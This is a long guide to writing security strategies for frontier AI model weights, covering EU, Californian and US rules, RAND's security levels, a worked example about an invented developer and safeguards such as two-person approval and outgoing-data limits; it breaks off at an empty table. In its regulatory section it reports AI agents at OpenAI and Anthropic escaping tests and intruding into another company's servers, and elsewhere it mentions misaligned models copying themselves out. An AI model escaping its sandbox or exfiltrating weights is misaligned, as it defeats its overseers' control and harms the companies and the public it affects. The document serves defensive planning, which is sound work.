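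According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025), general-purpose AI models on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the EU rules.

The word "adequate" is vague, and most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must show the AI Office, which enforces the law for the Commission, that it complies in another way.

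The Code's security commitment begins with a "Security Goal", in which the developer must specify which attackers its measures should stop, given its models' current and expected capabilities. None of the lawmakers' lists of questions included this. The goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. The developer therefore has some freedom over whether to include the hardest case, foreign intelligence services. If it leaves them out, it should explain why, since they have both the means and a motive to steal a frontier model.

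The Code then lists mitigations. A signatory can replace one with another measure that achieves the same purpose, and it can introduce them in stages as its models become more capable. They fall under five headings:

- **General security:** strong login controls, prompt software updates and protection against malicious email and portable drives.
- **Stored weights:** a register of every device and place that holds a copy, encryption, and limits on physical access.
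- **Access to weights:** approval of each person and program that can reach them, and a security review of the software involved.
- **Insiders:** background checks, measures to stop a model copying itself out, and checks for tampering with training data.
- **Assurance:** regular test attacks, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and independent reviews where the firm lacks expertise.

The commitment exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible for public safety, because a thief could use the free model instead, but the developer might still lose a lot of money if its own model were stolen.

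Signatories describe their security measures in two documents. The Safety and Security Framework sets out their general approach. They must give it to the AI Office unredacted within five business days of adopting it, and reassess it at least once a year. The Model Report, due by the time a model goes on the market, describes the protections for that model. Signatories publish only summaries of the two documents, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out details that would weaken their security or reveal commercial secrets, so the regulator may know far more than the public.

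The maximum fine for violating the Act is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can also demand access to a model and order the developer to reduce risks.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' intrusions. Reuters reported on 31 July that the Commission was already talking to both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal questions, titled "Simple request for information". Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

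Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, explained the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, and especially how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how developers monitor the use of released models. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests. But Euractiv gives that figure for the questions on copyright, so the number of companies asked about security may be much smaller.

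If a company does not answer the Commission's questions, the Commission can issue a second request and then impose a fine, Euractiv reports. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that incomplete or misleading information can also bring a fine. Skipping an awkward question is therefore risky with the Commission, though it has few consequences for a company in Congress.

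On 9 October Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office, that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, and had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report.

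The European Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026, or they could slip to January, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Before the Commission could impose a fine, the companies could see the file and respond in writing to preliminary findings, under procedural rules summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

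The companies have a serious defence, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents got out during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". A Commission official told Euronews in response that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Bot Mutiny notes that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

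The wording of the exemption supports both sides. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent running code on another company's servers has reached the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these break-ins. The argument about internal research looks weaker, since it applies the Act to the stage that the exemption covers. The Commission would have a stronger case if an agent had been running on a model already on sale in Europe, because the exemption ends when a model goes on the market.

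The dispute affects security strategies most in how they cover internal models. If Scannell is right, the Act alone would not require a developer to tell the EU how it protects its most valuable models until it launches them. Signatories of the Code have less freedom because they have promised to protect their models throughout the lifecycle. California's law avoids the problem because it expressly covers unreleased weights.

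### A voluntary scheme under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Unlike Biden's order, it does not require developers to report anything. It directs agencies to design a scheme in which a developer can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The scheme covers models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models qualify, and Ropes & Gray observe that a developer may therefore not know in advance whether its model will be covered.

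A developer that stays out of the voluntary scheme faces no penalty. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) rules out using the scheme to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ropes & Gray still expects some pressure to join, because voluntary schemes that most of an industry accepts tend to become the standard for judging companies.

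The order's security terms cover the government's access to models. The text in the Federal Register makes that access depend on "appropriate" rules for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and for how officials may use the model and what they may disclose. These terms bind the government's handling of the model as well as the developer's, which is necessary because a federal system holding a frontier model would be another place to steal it from. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. The order leaves open what "access" means, though officials who send questions to a model on the developer's servers create much less risk than officials who hold a copy of the weights.

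The order gave the agencies until 1 August 2026 to design the scheme and let them decide which protections were "appropriate". It creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a developer whose model leaked from a federal computer could not sue under the order alone. Developers should therefore secure the protections in a written agreement before handing anything over. Their security strategies should treat the government's access like anyone else's and state who can use the model, where any copy is stored and when officials must delete it.

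On 5 June Trump issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, directing defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this could include information sharing, joint testing and technical support. A developer that cannot yet protect its weights from a foreign state could say in its strategy which of these it needs.

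### Annual reports and statements to the public

A developer whose shares trade on an American stock exchange must also describe its security to investors. Since December 2023, Securities and Exchange Commission rules have required listed companies to explain in each annual report how they identify and manage material cybersecurity risks, "in sufficient detail for a reasonable investor to understand" the process. The company must also state what role its board and managers play and whether it uses outside assessors.

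These rules cover a company's entire business, so Microsoft or Alphabet might satisfy them without mentioning model weights. They would have to discuss the weights only if theft posed a material risk, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. A large company with many products can argue that the risk isn't material, but a company whose value depends mostly on one family of models could hardly do so.

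Investors and regulators can also use published statements against a company. The SEC sued SolarWinds in October 2023, alleging, among other things, that the security statement on its website described better practices than the company had. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but allowed the fraud claims about that statement to proceed. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether SolarWinds had misled anyone. Even so, investors' lawyers are likely to read the framework that a listed developer publishes for California.

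Unlisted developers face a similar risk from the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. On 14 October 2026, the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites. The FTC can ask a court to enforce these demands.

### Which duties apply to whom

| Instrument | Who is covered | What they must write about security | Who receives it, and how often | Maximum penalty |
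|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (ended January 2025) | Companies training models above 10^26 operations | Protection of the training process and weights | Federal government; quarterly under the proposed rule | $10,000 or a year in prison |
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | How they protect unreleased weights | The public; reviewed yearly | $1 million per violation |
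| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Close to California's definition | Cybersecurity practices | The public | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10^25 operations | Under the Code, the attackers they aim to stop and their mitigations | AI Office, in full; the public, in summary; reassessed yearly and for each new model | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
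| Executive Order 14409 | Volunteers with models that pass a classified test | No account of their own security; terms for the handover | Federal government; for each model | None |
| US securities rules | Listed companies | How they manage material cybersecurity risks | Investors; yearly | Depends on the case |

Suppose an unlisted company had revenue of $600 million last year and sells access to its model in California and the EU. Its revenue is above California's threshold, but its duties also depend on how much computing it used for training. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters (weights) the model uses for each token and by the number of tokens in its training data. With 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, that is 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 3 × 10^25 operations. This is above the EU's computing threshold but below California's, so the company would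 have to meet the European security duty but would not have to publish a framework in California.

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and both laws would apply. A company just below California's threshold should keep counting operations after the first training run, because later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could put the same model above the threshold.

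With the larger model, the company must publish a framework under California law describing how it protects unreleased weights, and review it every year. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, about 0.17% of its revenue. In the EU, it must provide adequate security and, if it has signed the Code, send the AI Office its full framework and a report on the model. The maximum EU fine is the higher of 3% of its turnover, which is $18 million, and €15 million, which is also $18 million at $1.20 to the euro and slightly more if the euro is stronger.

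If the company also offers the model in New York, the RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. Following Executive Order 14409 remains optional, and the securities rules would matter only if the company listed its shares. If its revenue last year had been $450 million, California's framework duty would not yet apply, even if revenue had since risen above $600 million. The European duties would be the same.

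The company should write the European version first, because the Code requires it to name the attackers it aims to stop, and then adapt it for California. The public text can omit sensitive details, but the two versions must not contradict each other. If the company tells the AI Office about a weakness in a protection but tells Californians that the protection is complete, it gives the attorney general evidence of a misleading statement.

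## Stating what is protected, against whom, and to what level

A developer should start its security strategy with a list of what it has to protect, including every copy, because it cannot guard a copy it has forgotten. RAND's 2024 report on model weights includes extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways thieves get around a security system. A thief needs only one such copy, however well the developer protects the others. For each copy, the list should record where it is, who can reach it, and whether those people can take it away or only use it.

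### Listing the assets

RAND considered five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, internal use by the firm's staff, access through an API (the interface by which customers' software sends requests), and copies that some customers run on their own premises. A developer can check each setting to find copies of its model's weights. Training also produces checkpoints, snapshots of the weights that engineers save so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. A late checkpoint is almost as useful to a thief as the finished model, but it may sit in ordinary backup storage.

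The list of people with access has to include people outside the company, such as contractors. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given to a contractor, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on internal models. Similarly, a former member of Anthropic's security team said in the February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that Chinese spies obtained plans for the F-35 fighter by first getting into less secure companies that worked on it.

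Internal models are easy to undercount because a firm may have many variants that it never plans to sell. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that firms look for several kinds. Some models do only internal jobs, such as research or monitoring other models for bad behaviour. "Helpful-only" versions lack the usual refusals so that staff can test what the model can do, and a thief might prefer them to the released version for the same lack of refusals. "Model organisms" are models that researchers train to deceive or cheat in order to study that behaviour. Other variants, such as the GPT-5.4 Cyber model that OpenAI offers to vetted defenders, have extra abilities or fewer restrictions in a sensitive field.

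These variants may never have been evaluated for dangerous capabilities, because firms usually evaluate the models they intend to release. The essay therefore recommends automatically checking what every internal model can do, which company systems it can reach, and how it differs from the model it came from. The firm should also consider what a thief could do with the model, and what damage would follow if someone tampered with it or if it acted against the company. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report included a section on the company's models, but according to the essay it grouped variants under a main model's name instead of listing each one.

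Besides the models, the list should cover training code, data, logs and the cryptographic keys that give access to everything else. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from leading developers, has the most detailed treatment. It classes a model's inputs and outputs as critical assets, because an attacker could use the inputs to plant hidden behaviour in the model and the outputs to train an imitation of it. Logs of customers' conversations contain many outputs, so a developer should not treat them as ordinary office records.

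In each entry, the firm should also state what kind of harm it wants to prevent. For weights, the main worry is usually theft. Much training data comes from public websites, so keeping it secret matters less than making sure nobody alters it. An emergency service that relies on a model would also care about sabotage that stops the model working.

### Why insights are harder to centralise

A firm can list where every copy of its weights is stored. From SL2 upwards, RAND's benchmarks require weights to be stored on servers rather than laptops, which removes a whole group of attacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that any firm could isolate its algorithmic insights as completely, because people need those insights to do their work. A spy who wants a training recipe can copy the code, steal the document that describes it or persuade one of its authors to talk.

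The study describes four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect. A short idea leaks more easily than a system of tens of thousands of lines of code. An idea that many engineers need is more exposed than one that only a small team knows. The form also matters, because a spy needs different methods to steal a slide than to get information someone remembers. Outsiders can also work out some insights from the product. Once a company sells a model that visibly reasons before answering, competitors know that the approach works, and the company can protect only the details.

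How much a thief would want the insight also depends on how easily it transfers to other models and how long it will stay useful before rivals find it or something better. The study found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend.

The researchers listed 44 methods of attack, six of them specific to insights. These include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, learning from former employees and drawing out secrets in conversation. The twenty experts they consulted were most concerned about human spying and careless talk, and judged that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords or former employees. This is a small group's opinion and doesn't measure how often leaks happen, but it is a good reason not to describe insights only by the server that holds the code.

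A developer can instead list insights in groups, such as "methods for training the next model to reason". For each group, it can record the document stores and code involved, how many people know part of the method, and how many know all of it. The full list is itself sensitive, since a competitor may learn from a heading which line of research succeeded.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

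A developer needs to describe the attackers it wants to stop in terms that outsiders also use. RAND's 2024 report provides such terms, based partly on interviews with 32 experts from government, security and AI companies. It sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. It then defines each security level, SL1 to SL5, by reference to the class with the same number.

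| Attacker class | People and time | Budget | Advantages and typical attackers | What the matching level offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No existing tools or access; hobbyist hackers | SL1 likely stops them |
| OC2 | One capable hacker, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking tools; professionals making opportunistic attacks | SL2 likely stops most |
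| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million; far less for an insider | Major hacking infrastructure or legitimate access; criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | SL3 likely stops them |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | State help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications; leading state hacking groups and many intelligence agencies | SL4 likely stops most of their standard operations |
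| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Access built up over decades; the few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5 could plausibly stop most |

The last column is worded more cautiously for SL5, where RAND says only that someone could plausibly claim the system would stop most top-priority operations. SL4 also leaves more risk than it may seem to, because the most capable countries can each mount over 100 standard operations a year. If an SL4 system stops 95% of these operations and one country makes five independent attempts on the same firm, the chance of stopping all five is 0.95^5, or about 77%.

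SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 is the first level to cover them, along with criminal gangs, because stopping either takes about the same investment. But a foreign intelligence service can also bribe an employee or get its own candidate hired. Such a person has a state's help as well as an insider's access, so a firm at SL3 should not assume it could stop them.

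RAND's benchmark for each level lists the measures that experts would expect to see as a minimum. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. RAND did not intend the lists as a complete standard, and a firm may reach the same result by other means. Strength in one area also does not make up for weakness in another, since excellent software security does not stop a bribed technician from carrying out a disk. A developer that claims a level should therefore explain why the attackers that level is meant to stop would fail, not just report how many of the measures it has adopted.

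### What has changed since 2024

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions in 2026 and added five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which correspond to the same attackers. A firm can choose different levels for weights and insights, and the study gives SL4 for weights with ISL2 for insights as a reasonable example. Protecting insights at a higher level than weights would make little sense, because the insight levels build on the protection of the weights and a thief who has the weights can learn some of the methods behind them.

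Thiergart and colleagues have begun to turn SL5, the highest level, into a detailed standard. Version 0.1, from March 2026, assumes the same attacker as RAND, with 1,000 specialists and $1 billion. It concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings and special hardware, and leaves many other controls to later versions. RAND's 2024 levels concern only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, whereas the draft standard also covers tampering and sabotage. It treats a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, but does not yet include measures designed for that case.

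A developer that writes "SL3" should say which version of RAND's scale it means and whether the claim covers tampering. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* defines security as preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models, which covers more than RAND's original scale does.

The budgets are more out of date, because AI has made skilled hacking cheaper. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reported in 2026 that AI agents could carry out complex cybersecurity tasks on their own. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says that the time from discovering a software flaw to confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A lone hacker with $10,000 may now be able to do what RAND expected of a team. A strategy should therefore describe what the attacker it is meant to stop can do, including with AI, and give the date the firm last revised that description.

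### Choosing a target

A developer should consider the consequences of theft before choosing a level on RAND's scale, which does not specify the level a developer needs. If a rival could gain only a few months' revenue from stealing a model, the developer can reasonably decide alone how much to spend on protecting it. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, people outside the company would bear most of the harm. Thiergart and colleagues consider SL5 most relevant to a developer that is close to automating AI research, because a thief could use such a model to build better ones.

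The next consideration is how much an attacker is likely to want the asset, since a state may be able to steal almost anything but cannot give every target top priority. A small developer whose best model trails a free one has little reason to plan for OC5, but the firm with the world's strongest model has to assume that several intelligence agencies want it. A company cannot observe this interest directly, so it should estimate it from what the asset would be worth to a foreign state, not from how few attacks it has noticed.

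Higher levels also cost money and slow down research. The SL5 draft requires the systems that can read the weights to be in one building, and staff to move large amounts of data out on encrypted physical media. It acknowledges that this might rule out training a model across several sites. Protecting insights at ISL5 could involve on-site living quarters, limits on travel and a ban on remote work. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such measures were worth the lost productivity. Some wanted to cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

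Anthropic accepted a delay of this kind in late 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A firm that waits alone risks falling behind, so each firm has a reason to choose a lower target than it would if all had to wait.

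Nevo adds in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that a company suffers only part of the harm from a theft. If a foreign state secretly plants a flaw in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits do not fall in peacetime. A security target that suits shareholders may therefore be too low for everyone else, so a strategy should state whose losses the company counted.

### Whether a company can stop a foreign state

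Experts disagree most about the top two levels. Some whom RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others said no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. In the February 2024 talk, the former Anthropic employee guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and cited RAND as saying the research might take five years.

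Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority state operation. He proposed that the US government build and own full-scale SL5 data centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, after trying out smaller ones. The task force behind the SL5 draft is more hopeful about companies. It wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. According to a staff profile from MATS, a research training programme, the team is now building mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers.

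RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) makes the most optimistic claim, that developers could build SL5 facilities today with proven technology. But these facilities would only run finished models, with limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials.

This only partly contradicts the earlier pessimism, because a sealed building that runs one finished model for a few users is much easier to defend than a company where hundreds of researchers change the model every day and millions of customers query it. The new design is good evidence that such a building is feasible, but RAND still recommends detailed design and prototyping, and nobody has yet shown that a working version would withstand attack. Training at SL5 also remains unproven. A developer that announces an SL5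 target should say which of these activities the target covers.

Staff vetting is the clearest case for government help, because a company can check references and interview candidates but cannot search intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever be enough for SL5. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests that, even without new regulation, the government could give developers more access to its vetting programmes and test attacks. Companies have less excuse for missing the lower security levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most firms could reach ISL1 and ISL2 quickly, and that ISL3 is probably possible without changing a company beyond recognition.

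Developers still seem to be some way from the higher security levels. The former Anthropic employee guessed in 2024 that most were between SL2 and SL3. In *Security*, a later talk, the head of the SL5 Task Force thought most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. He noted that companies do not state this publicly. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3 in 2026. These are informed guesses, and readers would have better evidence if a firm published its own level and the reasons for it.

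### A worked example

Larkfield is an invented, unlisted company with 600 employees and revenue of $600 million. It sells access to a model called Larkfield 3. In October 2026 it finished training a stronger model, Larkfield 4, which its staff and their AI agents use for research. It plans to release Larkfield 4 in April 2027. In December 2026 its security team draws up this list:

| Asset | Where it is | Who can reach it | Level today | Target |
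|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield 3 weights | Cloud servers in two regions | 14 staff can copy them; customers can only query the model | SL2 | SL3 by September 2027 |
| Larkfield 4 weights, including a helpful-only version | Training and research clusters | 45 staff can copy them; 220 staff and their agents can query the model | SL2 | SL3 by September 2027; SL4 by December 2028 |
| Larkfield 4 checkpoints | Training cluster; backups with a second cloud provider | 60 staff and the provider's administrators can copy them | SL1 | SL2 by January 2027, then as for the weights |
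| Training code and insights | Code store, shared documents, chat and 180 laptops | 180 staff know parts; six know the full training method | ISL1 | ISL2 by March 2027; ISL3 by December 2027 |
| Training data | Cloud storage | 90 staff can change it | Stops tampering by OC2 | Stop tampering by OC3 by September 2027 |
| Customer and security logs | Cloud storage | 35 staff can read them | SL2 | SL3 by September 2027 |

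Larkfield's team had thought its best model was at SL2, but it is really at SL1 because a thief could take an almost identical checkpoint from the backups. Moving the backups to the main servers would be the cheapest improvement on the list. For training data, Larkfield names the attacker because RAND's levels do not cover tampering.

Larkfield chooses SL3 for the released model because a criminal gang could sell a stolen copy or use it without safeguards, while a foreign state could soon get something similar elsewhere. The internal model is about six months ahead of anything Larkfield's rivals sell and can do much of a researcher's work, so an intelligence agency would have good reason to want it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that firms protect any internal model riskier than their best released one against at least OC4, and Larkfield adopts this as its target.

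The cost is harder to justify to shareholders. Suppose SL4 costs $120 million a year, a fifth of revenue, and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1%. If a theft would cost Larkfield $2 billion, SL4 saves the company an expected 4% of that, or $80 million a year, which is less than it costs. If the theft would also do $10 billion of harm to other people, the expected saving is 4% of $12 billion, or $480 million a year, four times the cost. Nobody can estimate these chances precisely, but whether SL4 is worth paying for can depend on whose losses the firm counts.

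Larkfield will have released its current internal model long before December 2028, and may have trained two better ones. It should therefore apply the SL4 target to whichever model is its strongest at the time, rather than to Larkfield 4 by name. Until September 2027, a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee might be able to steal the model, and until the end of 2028, a capable state might be able to do so with an ordinary operation. Because of these risks, Larkfield decides not to start training a stronger model until it has reached SL3.

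The strategy could state its main target this way: "By December 2028 we aim to stop most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies, including operations that recruit our staff, from stealing our strongest model. Today we could not reliably stop a professional hacker. We do not expect to stop a state's top-priority operation without government help." The public version might leave out the second sentence until the company has moved the backups, but a regulator should see it.

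### Wording that hides the target

If Larkfield had written that it "protects model weights with multiple layers of advanced security", it would not have named an attacker. A reader can test such a sentence by asking which thefts would show that the firm had missed its target. If theft by a teenager and theft by a foreign army would count equally, the firm has not set a target.

"Industry-standard security" is little better. General frameworks such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, from the American standards agency, let each organisation decide what it needs, and RAND warns that firms can therefore end up with very different ideas of good security. If the guesses about today's developers are right, a company could truthfully claim to match the industry and still be unable to reliably stop a foreign intelligence service.

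Strategies often exclude insiders by using the word "external". "We defend against external attackers up to organised criminal groups" sounds like SL3, but it covers only part of OC3 because it leaves out employees who already have passwords. A firm that cannot yet defend against its own staff should say so and give a date by which it expects to, as it would for any other attacker.

A sentence about "our deployed models" or "our products" can leave out internal models. Larkfield could truthfully report that its products had reached SL3 while the helpful-only version of its best model was stored on a research cluster at SL2. The safer wording is "every model we hold", followed by a list of any exceptions and the reason for each.

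## Describing the safeguards: systems, staff and AI agents

Once a developer has named the attackers it wants to stop, it has to explain what would stop them. Published explanations are often too short to check. In a February 2025 report on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it was "implementing strict access controls" to protect its training environments and algorithmic secrets. A reader can't tell whether the controls covered backups, how much of the work was finished, or how many people could still bypass them.

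A description is much more useful if it gives the safeguard's scope, its state of completion, the person responsible and any exceptions. The state of completion is the easiest of these to leave vague, because a developer can truthfully write "we are implementing" for years. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive on the company's website, is more precise. For a goal about testing defences against misuse, it keeps the original wording and the dates when Anthropic set the goal (19 February 2026), aimed to complete it (1 January 2027) and completed it (6 October 2026). A job title is enough to identify the person responsible, and giving a name would show a foreign intelligence service whom to approach.

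### Fewer copies and fewer people

Model weights are easier to protect when the developer keeps fewer copies. Each copy needs its own access rules, monitoring and software updates, so a firm that keeps its weights on a few servers can spend more on guarding each one. However, researchers lose the convenience of having a copy close at hand. The firm also needs more than one copy, because a fire or a mistake could destroy a single one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* recommends backups for this reason, and recommends encrypting both the backups and the originals.

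Most people who work with a model only need to send it text and read the replies, which they can do through an interface that never exposes the weights. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need more access. The developer can run their analysis programs where the weights are stored and send back only the results, but someone must then review each new program, which slows the research. A strategy should count these researchers separately from people who can only query the model and people who can copy its weights.

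The Frontier Model Forum also advises firms to avoid permanent credentials. With temporary access, an engineer requests a permission that expires after a few hours, so a thief who steals the engineer's login at any other time gets very little. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had reconfigured its research systems to reduce permanent access privileges.

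Requiring two people to approve each copy of a model protects against a lone insider. Larkfield, the invented developer, has 45 staff who can copy its strongest model. Suppose each of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.999^45, or about 4.4%. If every copy needs two people, a theft requires at least two willing staff, and the chance of that is about 0.1%.

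Requiring two people to approve a request gives less protection than it might seem, because one thief may recruit another and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it. An administrator who can switch the rule off can also act alone. The strategy should specify who can change the rule, whether changing it also takes two people, and what happens in an emergency when only one engineer is available.

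An intruder who can run their own software on the right machine may never need to ask for approval. Anthropic addresses this with "binary allowlisting", which lets only approved programs run. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists it among the measures RAND expects at SL4. It means staff have to wait when they want to install a new tool, but some evidence suggests that such basic measures are worth the inconvenience. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* draws on an analysis of 70 breaches and concludes that three measures could have prevented or seriously hindered more than 65% of them: logins that need a physical device, a ban on unapproved programs, and blocking outgoing connections by default. The figure depends on one author's judgement, made after the breaches, of what would have worked.

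"Only authorised personnel can access our model weights" is a weak sentence because any company could truthfully write it, whomever it authorises. Larkfield could instead write: "Since 1 December 2026, copying the weights of any model on our main servers has required approval from two people in different teams, and the approval expires after four hours. The head of infrastructure is responsible for this rule, which does not yet cover the backups at our second cloud provider. We will move those backups to our main servers by 31 January 2027."

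### Encryption, and hardware that only answers queries

Firms commonly encrypt weights in storage and as they move between machines, so a thief who steals a disk can't read the weights on it without the key. But to run a model, an ordinary server has to hold the weights unencrypted in its memory, where an intruder who controls the machine may be able to read them. A firm can therefore accurately state that it encrypts all weights at rest and in transit, yet leave out the state in which they are most exposed.

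Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area that the machine's own administrators cannot read. To get the key to the weights, the processor must first send a signed report of the software it is running. A separate key server releases the key only if the report matches an approved list. This protects the weights from a cloud provider's staff and from an intruder in the operating system. It doesn't help if the approved software has a flaw, or if someone gets malicious code onto the approved list. It is also weaker against people with physical access to the machine. In 2025, academic researchers defeated several of these protections by attaching cheap equipment to a server's memory.

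Experts want more than this. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank the most important work in AI security. The leaders ranked confidential computing fourth and a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth. The module is a device built to resist attempts to open or alter it. In the strictest design, the developer would load the weights in encrypted form, and the device would accept queries and return answers. It would have no command for reading the weights out, so even a dishonest administrator could not copy them over the network.

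Gekker and colleagues list the module as something the field still has to design and build, and a developer that plans to rely on one should say so. It would suit finished models much better than models in training, whose weights change constantly. A large model also runs on many chips, so the protection would have to enclose all of them and the cables between them. Researchers could not look inside the model unless the designers had allowed for it. A criminal with a stolen login could still misuse the model or collect its answers to train an imitation.

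"We protect our weights with state-of-the-art encryption" is weak because it doesn't say when the weights are encrypted or who holds the keys. A strong version would be: "We are encrypting Larkfield 3's weights in memory on the servers that answer customers' requests. We finished this in one region in November 2026 and will finish the other by June 2027. The head of cloud security is responsible and controls the keys. Weights in use on our training and research clusters are still unencrypted, and we have no date for changing that."

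### How a limit on outgoing data slows a thief

The size of a frontier model gives the defender an advantage. If the developer caps how fast data can leave its network, a thief needs a long time to send out the weights, and the developer has that time to notice. Anthropic listed such limits in May 2025 among the measures protecting its weights against attackers who do not work for a state. The time a theft takes is:

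time = number of parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ total outgoing rate

A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. At 1 megabyte a second, sending it out takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days.

A thief can shorten this time by compressing the weights. Ordinary compression might shrink the file by 30% without losing anything. Rounding each weight to four bits shrinks it by 75%, and the model often works nearly as well afterwards. If the limit applies to each machine separately, a thief who controls ten machines gets ten times the total rate. The time may also be shorter because the developer chose a higher limit to keep its researchers happy.

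| Case | Data to send | Total rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
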